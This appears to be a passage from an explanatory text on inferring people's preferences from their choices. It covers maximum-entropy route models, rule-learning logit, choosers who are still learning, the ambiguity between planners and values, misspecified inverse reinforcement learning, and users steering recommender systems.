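The economist Alfred Galichon explains that a market of people with Gumbel errors behaves as if one representative person were choosing the shares of the options to maximize their average value plus the entropy of the shares. Random errors and entropy maximization therefore lead to the same formula.

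### Adding up a million routes

A driver who passes twenty junctions in a row, with two roads onward from each, has over a million possible routes. Adding them up one by one would be slow, but many routes share roads. The algorithm exploits this by working backwards from the destination, where it sets Z to 1. For every other junction,

Z(junction) = sum, over the roads leaving it, of exp(−cost of the road) × Z(next junction).

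In the twenty-junction example, this takes 40 exponentials instead of a million.

Suppose a driver can go from A to B directly at a cost of 3, or first to a fork at a cost of 1 and then along either of two roads to B that cost 2 each. We calculate Z backwards from B. At the fork it is 2e^(−2), or 0.271. At A it is e^(−3) + e^(−1) × 0.271, or 0.149. The direct road contributes 0.050 of the total at A, so the driver takes it with probability one third.

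A second pass works forwards from the start. Two thirds of the trips go to the fork and split evenly between its two roads, so each of the three routes has a probability of one third. The algorithm then multiplies each road's probability by its features and adds the results to get the expected feature counts for the gradient. Because a real street network contains loops, routes could go on for ever, so the algorithm stops after a large fixed number of steps.

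Replacing the sum in the backward pass with a maximum gives a standard method for finding the lowest-cost route, so for this problem summing over all the routes is about as easy as optimizing. This works because costs add up road by road, and the cost of the rest of a trip doesn't depend on how the driver reached the junction. With a rule such as "avoid crossing the same bridge twice", the algorithm would have to track which bridges the driver had already crossed. The redundancy rule for cameras links choices in a similar way. For matchings, the sum is intractable even though optimizing is easy.

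### Routes compared with margins

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their map of the Pittsburgh area had over 300,000 road segments, described by 22 features for road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. They divided the data into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used a fifth of the rest for training and the other 7,403 trips for testing.

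One rival, max-margin planning, looks for costs under which the driver's route beats every other route by a margin. Another is an action-based model, which assigns probabilities to the turns at each junction according to the best route available after each turn. The simplest baseline predicts the fastest route. Given the start and end of each test trip, the methods predicted the drivers' routes as follows:

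| Method | Average share of the distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the distance correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Max-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based model, cheapest route under its costs | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-entropy model's advantage over each rival was statistically significant. Margin methods suit a driver whose routes are clearly the best under some set of costs. According to Ziebart and colleagues, they have serious drawbacks when no such costs exist, either because the driver is imperfect or because the map leaves out something that matters. Real taxi trips are probably of this kind, and on them the maximum-entropy model did better than max-margin planning, which is designed for optimized choices. The gain was modest, at 3.5 percentage points in the share of the distance and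 6.4 in the share of trips.

Probabilities are also useful when the destination is unknown. A single unnecessary turn makes a destination less likely under the maximum-entropy model, whereas a model that requires every route to be optimal would rule it out. Bayes' rule combines this evidence with how often drivers go to that destination. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), by the same group, uses this approach to predict a driver's next turn, route and destination.

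Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy model gives equally good routes equal probabilities, which they present as an advantage over the action-based model. In their example of three routes, two of which share a first road, the action-based model gives the direct route 50% and the others 25% each. But equal probabilities bring back the red bus and blue bus problem. If the two roads after the fork differ only in which side of a small park they pass, 50% for the direct route may be the better prediction. The maximum-entropy model still predicted the taxi routes better overall, so the problem can't have outweighed its advantages there.

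### Learning logical rules inside the formula

The taxi model learns weights for 22 features chosen in advance. *Logic-Logit* (Zhang, Ren and Li, 2025) presents a method that also learns the features. Each feature is a rule made of conditions joined by "and", such as "the price is below $500,000 and a good school is within five miles". Each rule has a weight, and the value of an option is the sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies. These rules closely resemble Brafman's preference rules.

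Different people may follow different rules, so the model also divides the population into types, each with its own rules and its own share of the choosers. A mixture of types can avoid the red-bus problem for the population as a whole. If half the commuters strongly prefer cars and half strongly prefer buses, a new blue bus takes passengers only from the red one.

Fifty basic conditions allow about 10¹⁵ combinations, far too many to try, so the learner searches at two levels.

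The outer search, based on the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, adds one type of chooser at a time. It weights each recorded choice by 1 divided by the probability the current mixture assigns to it, so a choice with a predicted probability of 1% counts ten times as much as one with 10%. The search then looks for a type that would make the heavily weighted choices likely, adds it to the mixture, and adjusts the shares of all the types.

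The inner search finds the rules for each new type by a method called column generation:

1. Start with no rules.
2. Generate candidates, beginning with single conditions and moving on to longer combinations, partly by extending rules already found and partly at random.
3. Give each candidate a weight of zero and compute the gradient for that weight. A large gradient means that changing the weight would improve the fit.
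4. Add the most promising candidates, refit all the weights, and repeat.

The software then drops rules with small weights to keep the list readable. Unlike ILASP, which returns the shortest rules that fit all the examples, this search isn't guaranteed to find the best set. It could miss a useful pair of conditions if neither condition seems useful alone and the random candidates don't include the pair.

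A condition that holds for every option in a menu cancels out of the logit formula, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same number. For example, a patient's low blood pressure can't explain a doctor's choice of treatment unless the rule also mentions something about the treatment. Brafman's language likewise requires the head of a rule to be something the software controls, and puts the facts it can't control in the condition.

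### Products, hotels and sepsis treatments

In a first test, Zhang and colleagues invented three types of customer with three rules each and simulated purchases from 5,000 menus of 20 products. The learner recovered eight of the nine rules exactly. They also measured how well the model predicted new choices in simulated data, hotel bookings on Expedia and treatments for sepsis patients in intensive care. The scores below are the average of minus the log-probability that each method gave to the actual choice, so lower is better:

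| Data | Options per choice | Mixed logit | Best neural network | Logic-Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated purchases | 20 | 2.768 | 2.575 | 2.584 |
| Hotels, 10,000 training searches | 28–32 | 2.958 | 3.070 | 2.968 |
| Hotels, 50,000 training searches | 15–32 | 2.834 | 2.753 | 2.817 |
| Sepsis treatments | 14 | not tested | 2.432 | 2.171 |

Mixed logit assumes a mixture of types of chooser, each valuing an option by a weighted sum of its original features, without logical rules. It scored slightly better than Logic-Logit on the smaller hotel dataset, although Zhang and colleagues describe Logic-Logit as the best model there. A plain neural network also picked the booked hotel more often than Logic-Logit, in 21.2% of searches compared with 17.4%. On the larger hotel dataset, several neural networks scored better than Logic-Logit. Logic-Logit's advantage on the hotel data is that people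 can read its rules.

It beat the networks most clearly on the sepsis data, where its top choice was the doctor's actual treatment about 26% of the time, compared with 7% to 10% for the networks. Guessing at random among the 14 treatments would give 7%. The networks did poorly because the data described the patients but included little about the treatments. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a regression with a separate set of weights for each treatment, which would be a natural comparison. They also deleted some records of the most common treatments to balance the data, so the learned weights don't reflect how often doctors chose each treatment in practice.

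The largest menu in these tests has 32 options, so the normalizing sum has at most 32 terms. A screen that can show any subset of twenty cameras has over a million possible displays. Computing a single gradient directly from 10,000 such choices would take about ten billion exponentials. Logic-Logit is evidence that a probability model can learn rules from choices, but it doesn't show how to do so when each outcome combines many settings.

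If the logit formula is correct, independence of irrelevant alternatives lets the learner replace the full menu with the chosen option and a uniform random sample of the others, and the estimates will still approach the true values as the data grow. But as with ILASP, a random sample of displays from a twenty-camera screen will hardly ever include the blank display, so the learner may need very many choices to find out that an operator dislikes it.

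### When the menu is wrong

Under the logit formula, leaving available options off a menu has a very different effect from including unavailable ones. Suppose a diner orders steak half the time, soup 30% of the time and fish 20% of the time, and the observer's list omits fish. If the observer discards the fish orders, the ratio of steak to soup is still 5 to 3, so the estimated difference in value between them is the same as with the full menu. Leaving out available options wastes data but does not distort the estimated values, as long as the formula is correct and the omissions don't depend on what she ordered.

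Ziebart and colleagues relied on something similar when they summed over a fixed class of reasonably good routes, rather than all possible ones, to save time. Under the model's assumptions, this shortcut introduces no bias if the training trips are limited to the same class.

Adding options that weren't available does distort the values. Suppose another diner orders soup and fish equally often, and the observer's menu also lists lobster, which the kitchen never has. If fish and lobster share a single weight for seafood, the fitted model gives them a combined probability of one half. The best-fitting weight, relative to soup, is then log(1/2), or −0.69, so the diner appears to dislike seafood when he likes it exactly as much as soup. More data would only make the observer more confident in this wrong estimate.

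People can also shorten the menu themselves. Zhang and colleagues motivate their model with research showing that shoppers first use simple rules to pick a few options and then choose among them. But their formula sums over all the hotels in a search, including any the customer never looked at. The type that accounts for 85% of the fitted mixture chooses mainly by a hotel's position in the search results.

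Suppose thirty hotels are equally good, but half the customers look only at the first three. Each of the first three gets 18.3% of the bookings and each of the others 1.7%, a ratio of 11 to 1. A logit model that assumes every customer considers all thirty would give "is among the first three" a weight of log 11, or 2.4, although no customer cares about position. Its predictions would be accurate as long as the site kept its layout. If the site used the learned values to choose its recommendations, it would recommend the hotels already at the top.

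Expedia's data also include searches in which the hotels appeared in random order. Those searches would help separate the effect of a hotel's position from the effect of its quality, but Zhang and colleagues excluded them.

### When the errors are of another kind

Even with the right menu, the sizes of the learned values depend on how we assume people make errors. Under the logit formula, people make a mistake less often the more value they lose by it. But someone who is occasionally distracted makes small and large mistakes equally often.

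The diner from the first section values bread at 2, soup at 3 and steak at 300. Suppose she sees each pair of dishes equally often, and on 5% of evenings she is distracted and picks at random. She then picks the worse dish 2.5% of the time for every pair. The best-fitting logit values are about 0 for bread, 3 for soup and 6 for steak. These are in the right order, but the gap between bread and soup is the same as the gap between soup and steak, when the second gap is really 297 times the first.

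If a diner never made errors, her choices between single dishes would reveal only how she ranks them. The logit model also estimates how much more she likes one dish than another. It infers this from how often she errs, so the estimates are only as reliable as the model's assumption about why she errs.

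## Choosers who are still learning or who try to steer the learner

The logit model allows for mistakes, but it assumes that a person makes the same kinds of mistakes throughout. Many people get better with practice. A new subscriber to a film service may pick comedies for weeks before she discovers that she prefers thrillers. Her early choices come from an unfinished optimization, so they reflect what she believed about films at the time.

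*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from a chooser who is still learning what she likes. In each round she picks an option and finds out how much she enjoys it. The observer sees her picks but not her enjoyment, and has to estimate her values before each new pick.

### Two models of someone who is learning

The observer needs some assumption about how the viewer improves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider two.

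A *no-regret* learner is someone whose regret per round tends to zero. Regret now means the value that the viewer herself has lost by not always taking her best option. She may experiment for a long time, or find the best option at once and never try another.

A *Boltzmann* learner chooses according to the logit formula, using her current estimates of her own values, each multiplied by a fixed number β that measures how strongly differences in value affect her choices. Her estimates approach her true values fast enough that their average error tends to zero. But she keeps choosing worse options, because the formula always gives them some probability, so she is not a no-regret learner unless all the options are equally good.

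### Twenty evenings of comedies

Suppose two viewers, Carla and Dora, both value a thriller 1.39 more than a comedy. For the first 20 evenings, both believe that comedies are better by 1.39, and after that both know the truth. Carla always picks the genre she thinks is better. Dora is a Boltzmann learner with β = 1, so she picks the genre she thinks is better on 80% of evenings.

An observer who ignores the learning fits a logit model with β = 1 to all the picks so far. The estimated advantage of thrillers is the logarithm of the number of thrillers divided by the number of comedies:

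| Evenings so far | Carla's thrillers | Estimate for Carla | Dora's thrillers, on average | Estimate for Dora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | no finite value | 4 | −1.39 |
| 40 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 100 | 80 | 1.39 | 68 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 980 | 3.89 | 788 | 1.31 |

Until the 40th evening, the observer thinks that both women prefer comedies. The estimate for Dora then approaches the truth slowly because the 20 misleading evenings stay in the count. The estimate for Carla happens to be correct after 100 evenings, but it keeps growing without limit because she no longer makes mistakes. An observer who treats each of Carla's picks as a best choice also gets her preferences wrong, because the only values that fit all her picks make the two genres equally good.

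### What the observer can recover

For a no-regret learner like Carla, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose simply assuming that her favourite is whatever she picked last. An observer who recommends that option loses exactly as much value as she lost in the previous round. The observer's total loss is therefore at most her regret plus the largest loss possible in a single round. With Carla, the observer recommends the wrong genre on at most 21 evenings. If her choices also change the situation she is in, the observer remembers her last pick in each situation, which adds at most one single-round loss per situation.

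This rule finds only the favourite, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee more for no-regret learners in general. Suppose a viewer picks thrillers every evening from the start. She may value thrillers at 1 and comedies at 0, or both at ½. In either case her regret is zero and the observer sees the same choices, so the observer must make the same estimates. Those estimates cannot be close to both sets of values, so for at least one set the observer's total error grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

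Boltzmann learners reveal more because they keep picking their less preferred options. The observer can use the method from the table, choosing values that make the logit probabilities equal the choice frequencies so far. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the average error in the estimated values tends to zero. If the viewer's total error grows with the square root of the number of rounds, the observer's grows only slightly faster.

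This guarantee requires the observer to know β, since halving the assumed β doubles all the estimated differences in value. It applies only after the viewer has tried every option at least once, and its error bound is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest option. That is no problem with two genres, but an operator choosing among a million possible displays would need to make at least a million choices before the guarantee applied.

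| What the observer wants to know | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The favourite option | Possible: copy the last pick | Conjectured |
| The logit choice probabilities | Impossible in general | Conjectured |
| The values of all the options | Impossible in general | Possible, under the conditions above |

The two conjectures are already partly resolved. If every estimated value is within δ of the truth, the option with the highest estimated value is at most 2δ worse than the real favourite, so the result about values implies a weaker result about favourites. A similar argument works for the choice probabilities. There is still no guarantee that covers the early rounds and doesn't get worse when some options are rare.

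The observer also has to know which kind of learner the viewer is. Copying Dora's last pick means recommending comedies on about 20% of evenings forever, and inferring Carla's values from frequencies produces estimates that grow without limit. The paper contains no experiments testing which model describes real viewers better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann model unrealistically requires people to end up with perfect estimates of their own values.

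### A maximizer and a minimizer

Both models assume that the viewer is at least moving towards what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what behaviour reveals without any such assumption. They describe a person by a value function R and a *planner* p, the procedure that turns her values into behaviour. The planner contains all her skills, habits and biases. The observer knows what she would do in every situation, which is p(R), and has to work out both p and R from this.

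Consider a diner who orders steak whenever it is on the menu and soup otherwise. At least four explanations fit:

| How she chooses | What she values |
|---|---|
| Takes the dish with the highest value | Soup 3, steak 4 |
| Takes the dish with the lowest value | Soup −3, steak −4 |
| Orders steak if there is any, whatever her values are | Everything 0 |
| Takes the dish with the highest value | On each menu, 1 for the dish she orders and 0 for the rest |

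The second explanation reverses both her values and the way she chooses, so the two changes cancel. This works for any chooser. If −p is the planner that treats any values as p would treat their negatives, then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R. The third explanation is more flexible, because a planner that ignores values is compatible with any values. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any set of values. Yet software meant to give the diner what she values should serve steak under the first explanation and soup under the second.

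Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest, and ILASP does the same with rules. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a value function. They argue that this doesn't help:

1. Any such program becomes a description of the person's behaviour if one adds a short instruction to apply the planner to the values. So no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
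2. The third explanation consists of a description of the behaviour and a zero, so it is close to the minimum. The fourth is too.
3. The reversed explanation is about as long as the original, since a program needs only a few more symbols to reverse the signs.

A realistic account of the person would probably be longer than the third explanation, because it would have to describe her biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include both facts. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the realistic account is longer, and they state this as a conjecture. Their results also require a programming language that can express the basic operations briefly, since one could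 invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest.

This argument doesn't imply that simplicity should fail in physics, where it works well. A physicist could also make two changes to a theory that cancel each other out, but physicists can ignore such changes as long as the predictions stay the same. A follow-up post, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, points out that the purpose of finding someone's preferences is to satisfy them, not to predict their behaviour. For that purpose, it matters a great deal whether the signs of the preferences are right.

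### More menus, direct questions and added assumptions

Changing the menu or the prices resolved the ambiguity in earlier examples, but it doesn't work here because the four explanations predict the same choices from every menu. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the difficulty with a poker hand in which Alice has a full house and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think, based on the odds, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Watching her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards would help, but only if we assume that she then tries to get what she wants.

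Asking people directly has the same limitation. An answer is also an action, so the reversed explanation also predicts that the diner will say "steak". A single question is enough to reject the reversed values if we assume that people usually tell the truth about what they like, but the observer has to add that assumption to the data. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that people's judgements of their own values change with details such as the order of the questions.

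They call assumptions of this kind *normative*, because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and can't come from observation alone. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree on them. The methods in the earlier sections rely on them too. Margin methods assume that people choose what they value most, and the logit model assumes that people are more likely to choose better options. Either assumption excludes the minimizer. The theorem means that these methods' conclusions about values depend on an assumption we can't confirm from any log of choices, though it doesn't refute the methods.

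The assumption can also lead software to misjudge what people value. Suppose a company shows people manipulative advertisements and they buy the product. Software that treats every purchase as a best choice will conclude that they really like it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that another explanation fits equally well, in which the advertisements leave people's values unchanged but make them act against those values.

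### When the assumed chooser is the wrong one

An observer has to assume some model of how a person chooses, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies how wrong that model can be before it does harm. The observer in the paper has unlimited data but assumes a model that differs from the one the person follows. The observer may want the inferred values to lead to the same best behaviour as the true ones or, more strictly, to rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order.

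| Assumed chooser | The best behaviour is right if | The whole ranking is right if |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | The assumption is exactly right and she sometimes takes each of the best actions | No guarantee |
| Boltzmann | She takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | She is a Boltzmann chooser, with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | She is a chooser of this type, with any amount of randomness |

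Maximum causal entropy is a relative of the maximum-entropy model of taxi routes.

The observer's assumption that all of a person's actions are optimal explains the first row. The observer infers values that make those actions optimal, so if they weren't the best actions for the person, the inferred values are wrong about what is best.

The Boltzmann model tolerates many more errors, but mainly when inferring which option a person likes best. Suppose a diner likes steak best, then soup, then bread, but often takes bread because it is already on the table. She has steak 50% of the time, bread 40% and soup 10%. The observer correctly infers that steak is her favourite but ranks bread above soup, and so will wrongly choose bread over soup for her when there is no steak. Inferring the favourite still requires that the person choose it most often, which a viewer in her first weeks of watching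 comedies doesn't do.

Skalse and Abate also prove that almost no model guarantees that the observer will identify the best behaviour correctly if the observer is wrong about how much the person discounts the future. Suppose someone is in a hurry, and a meal loses 10% of its value to her for every minute it takes to reach. A snack bar meal worth 1 is one minute away, and a restaurant meal worth 2 is ten minutes away. After discounting, the snack bar meal is worth 0.9 and the restaurant meal about 0.7, so she goes to the snack bar. An observer who thinks that a meal loses only 1% a minute will conclude that the restaurant meal is worth at most 1.09 times as much to her as the snack bar meal.

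The same problem arises if the observer is wrong about the effects of actions, such as how long the walk takes. Even with the right model, no standard approach guarantees that the inferred values will still lead to the best behaviour if those effects change, for example because the restaurant opens a branch next door. These results require exact agreement. Skalse and Abate expect that an observer who is slightly wrong about discounting will usually be only slightly wrong about the best behaviour, but they don't analyse that case.

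### Choosing with the next suggestion in mind

Many recommendation systems make a mistake of this kind by treating a click as a choice between watching a video and not watching it, as if the user didn't care what the system would show her next. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) call a user *naive* if she always does what is best for her at the moment, and *strategic* if she maximizes the total value of everything she expects to see, given what she believes about the algorithm.

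One of their examples is a user who enjoys a cat video but worries that watching it will fill her feed with cats. Suppose each cat video is worth 2 to her, each video about her other interests is worth 3, and skipping a video is worth 0. She has time for ten videos. If she watches the first cat video, she expects nine more, for a total of 20. If she skips it, she expects nine videos about her other interests, for a total of 27, so skipping is her best choice.

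A recommender that compares only watching with skipping will infer that a cat video is worth no more to her than nothing. But she was choosing between two sequences of videos, so the correct inequality is

10 × V(cat) ≤ 9 × V(other).

This implies only that a cat video is worth at most 90% as much as one of the others. To infer this inequality, the recommender would have to know how far ahead she looks and what she believes about the algorithm. If she thought that only likes counted, she would watch the video without liking it.

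To test whether people behave this way, Cen and colleagues built a music player, recruited 750 participants and analysed data from 657 of them. Each participant listened to two five-minute sessions of songs. The software picked the songs at random, so nothing the participants did affected what they heard. At the start, half the participants read that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half read that the study was about the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, the researchers randomly split the participants into three groups. They told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the third no information about it.

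Participants who read about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who read about listening time. Those who received no information were in between. The promise of personal recommendations also raised the number of ratings by 3.6 and the number of songs skipped within five seconds by 3.0, and people spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to provide more feedback.

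The random songs and random assignment make this good evidence that people's feedback depends on what they believe about the algorithm. It is weaker evidence that the feedback misrepresents their tastes, because someone who rates more songs may be describing their tastes more accurately. If people were acting strategically, the descriptions should also have mattered more to those who expected recommendations, but the researchers found no clear sign of this. They suggest that participants already believed ratings were the best way to influence an algorithm.

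The survey after the experiment contains clearer cases of misleading feedback. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk music. Others said they avoided liking songs they enjoyed, or used private browsing to keep something out of their profile. About 47% of the answers described some kind of steering on platforms the participants used. This figure is rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

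*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) had predicted that strategic behaviour by users would be limited, if it existed at all, because people rarely think through how such a complex system will respond. The experiment suggests that users do behave strategically, but it doesn't show that they plan in much detail, since pressing the button that supposedly counts requires little planning.

Even simple steering can mislead a platform that compares two algorithms. Cen and colleagues describe a new algorithm that receives more likes than the old one. Users may like the new suggestions less and be pressing the like button more often to get different ones, but the platform would normally conclude that they prefer the new suggestions.

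A platform could try to correct for steering, but users who notice the correction may change their behaviour again. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) models this as a two-stage game. Users first choose what to watch with their future feed in mind, and the system then adjusts its suggestions. In equilibrium, users with different preferences behave differently enough for the system to tell them apart, so choices made to steer a recommender can still reveal preferences if the recommender accounts for the steering.
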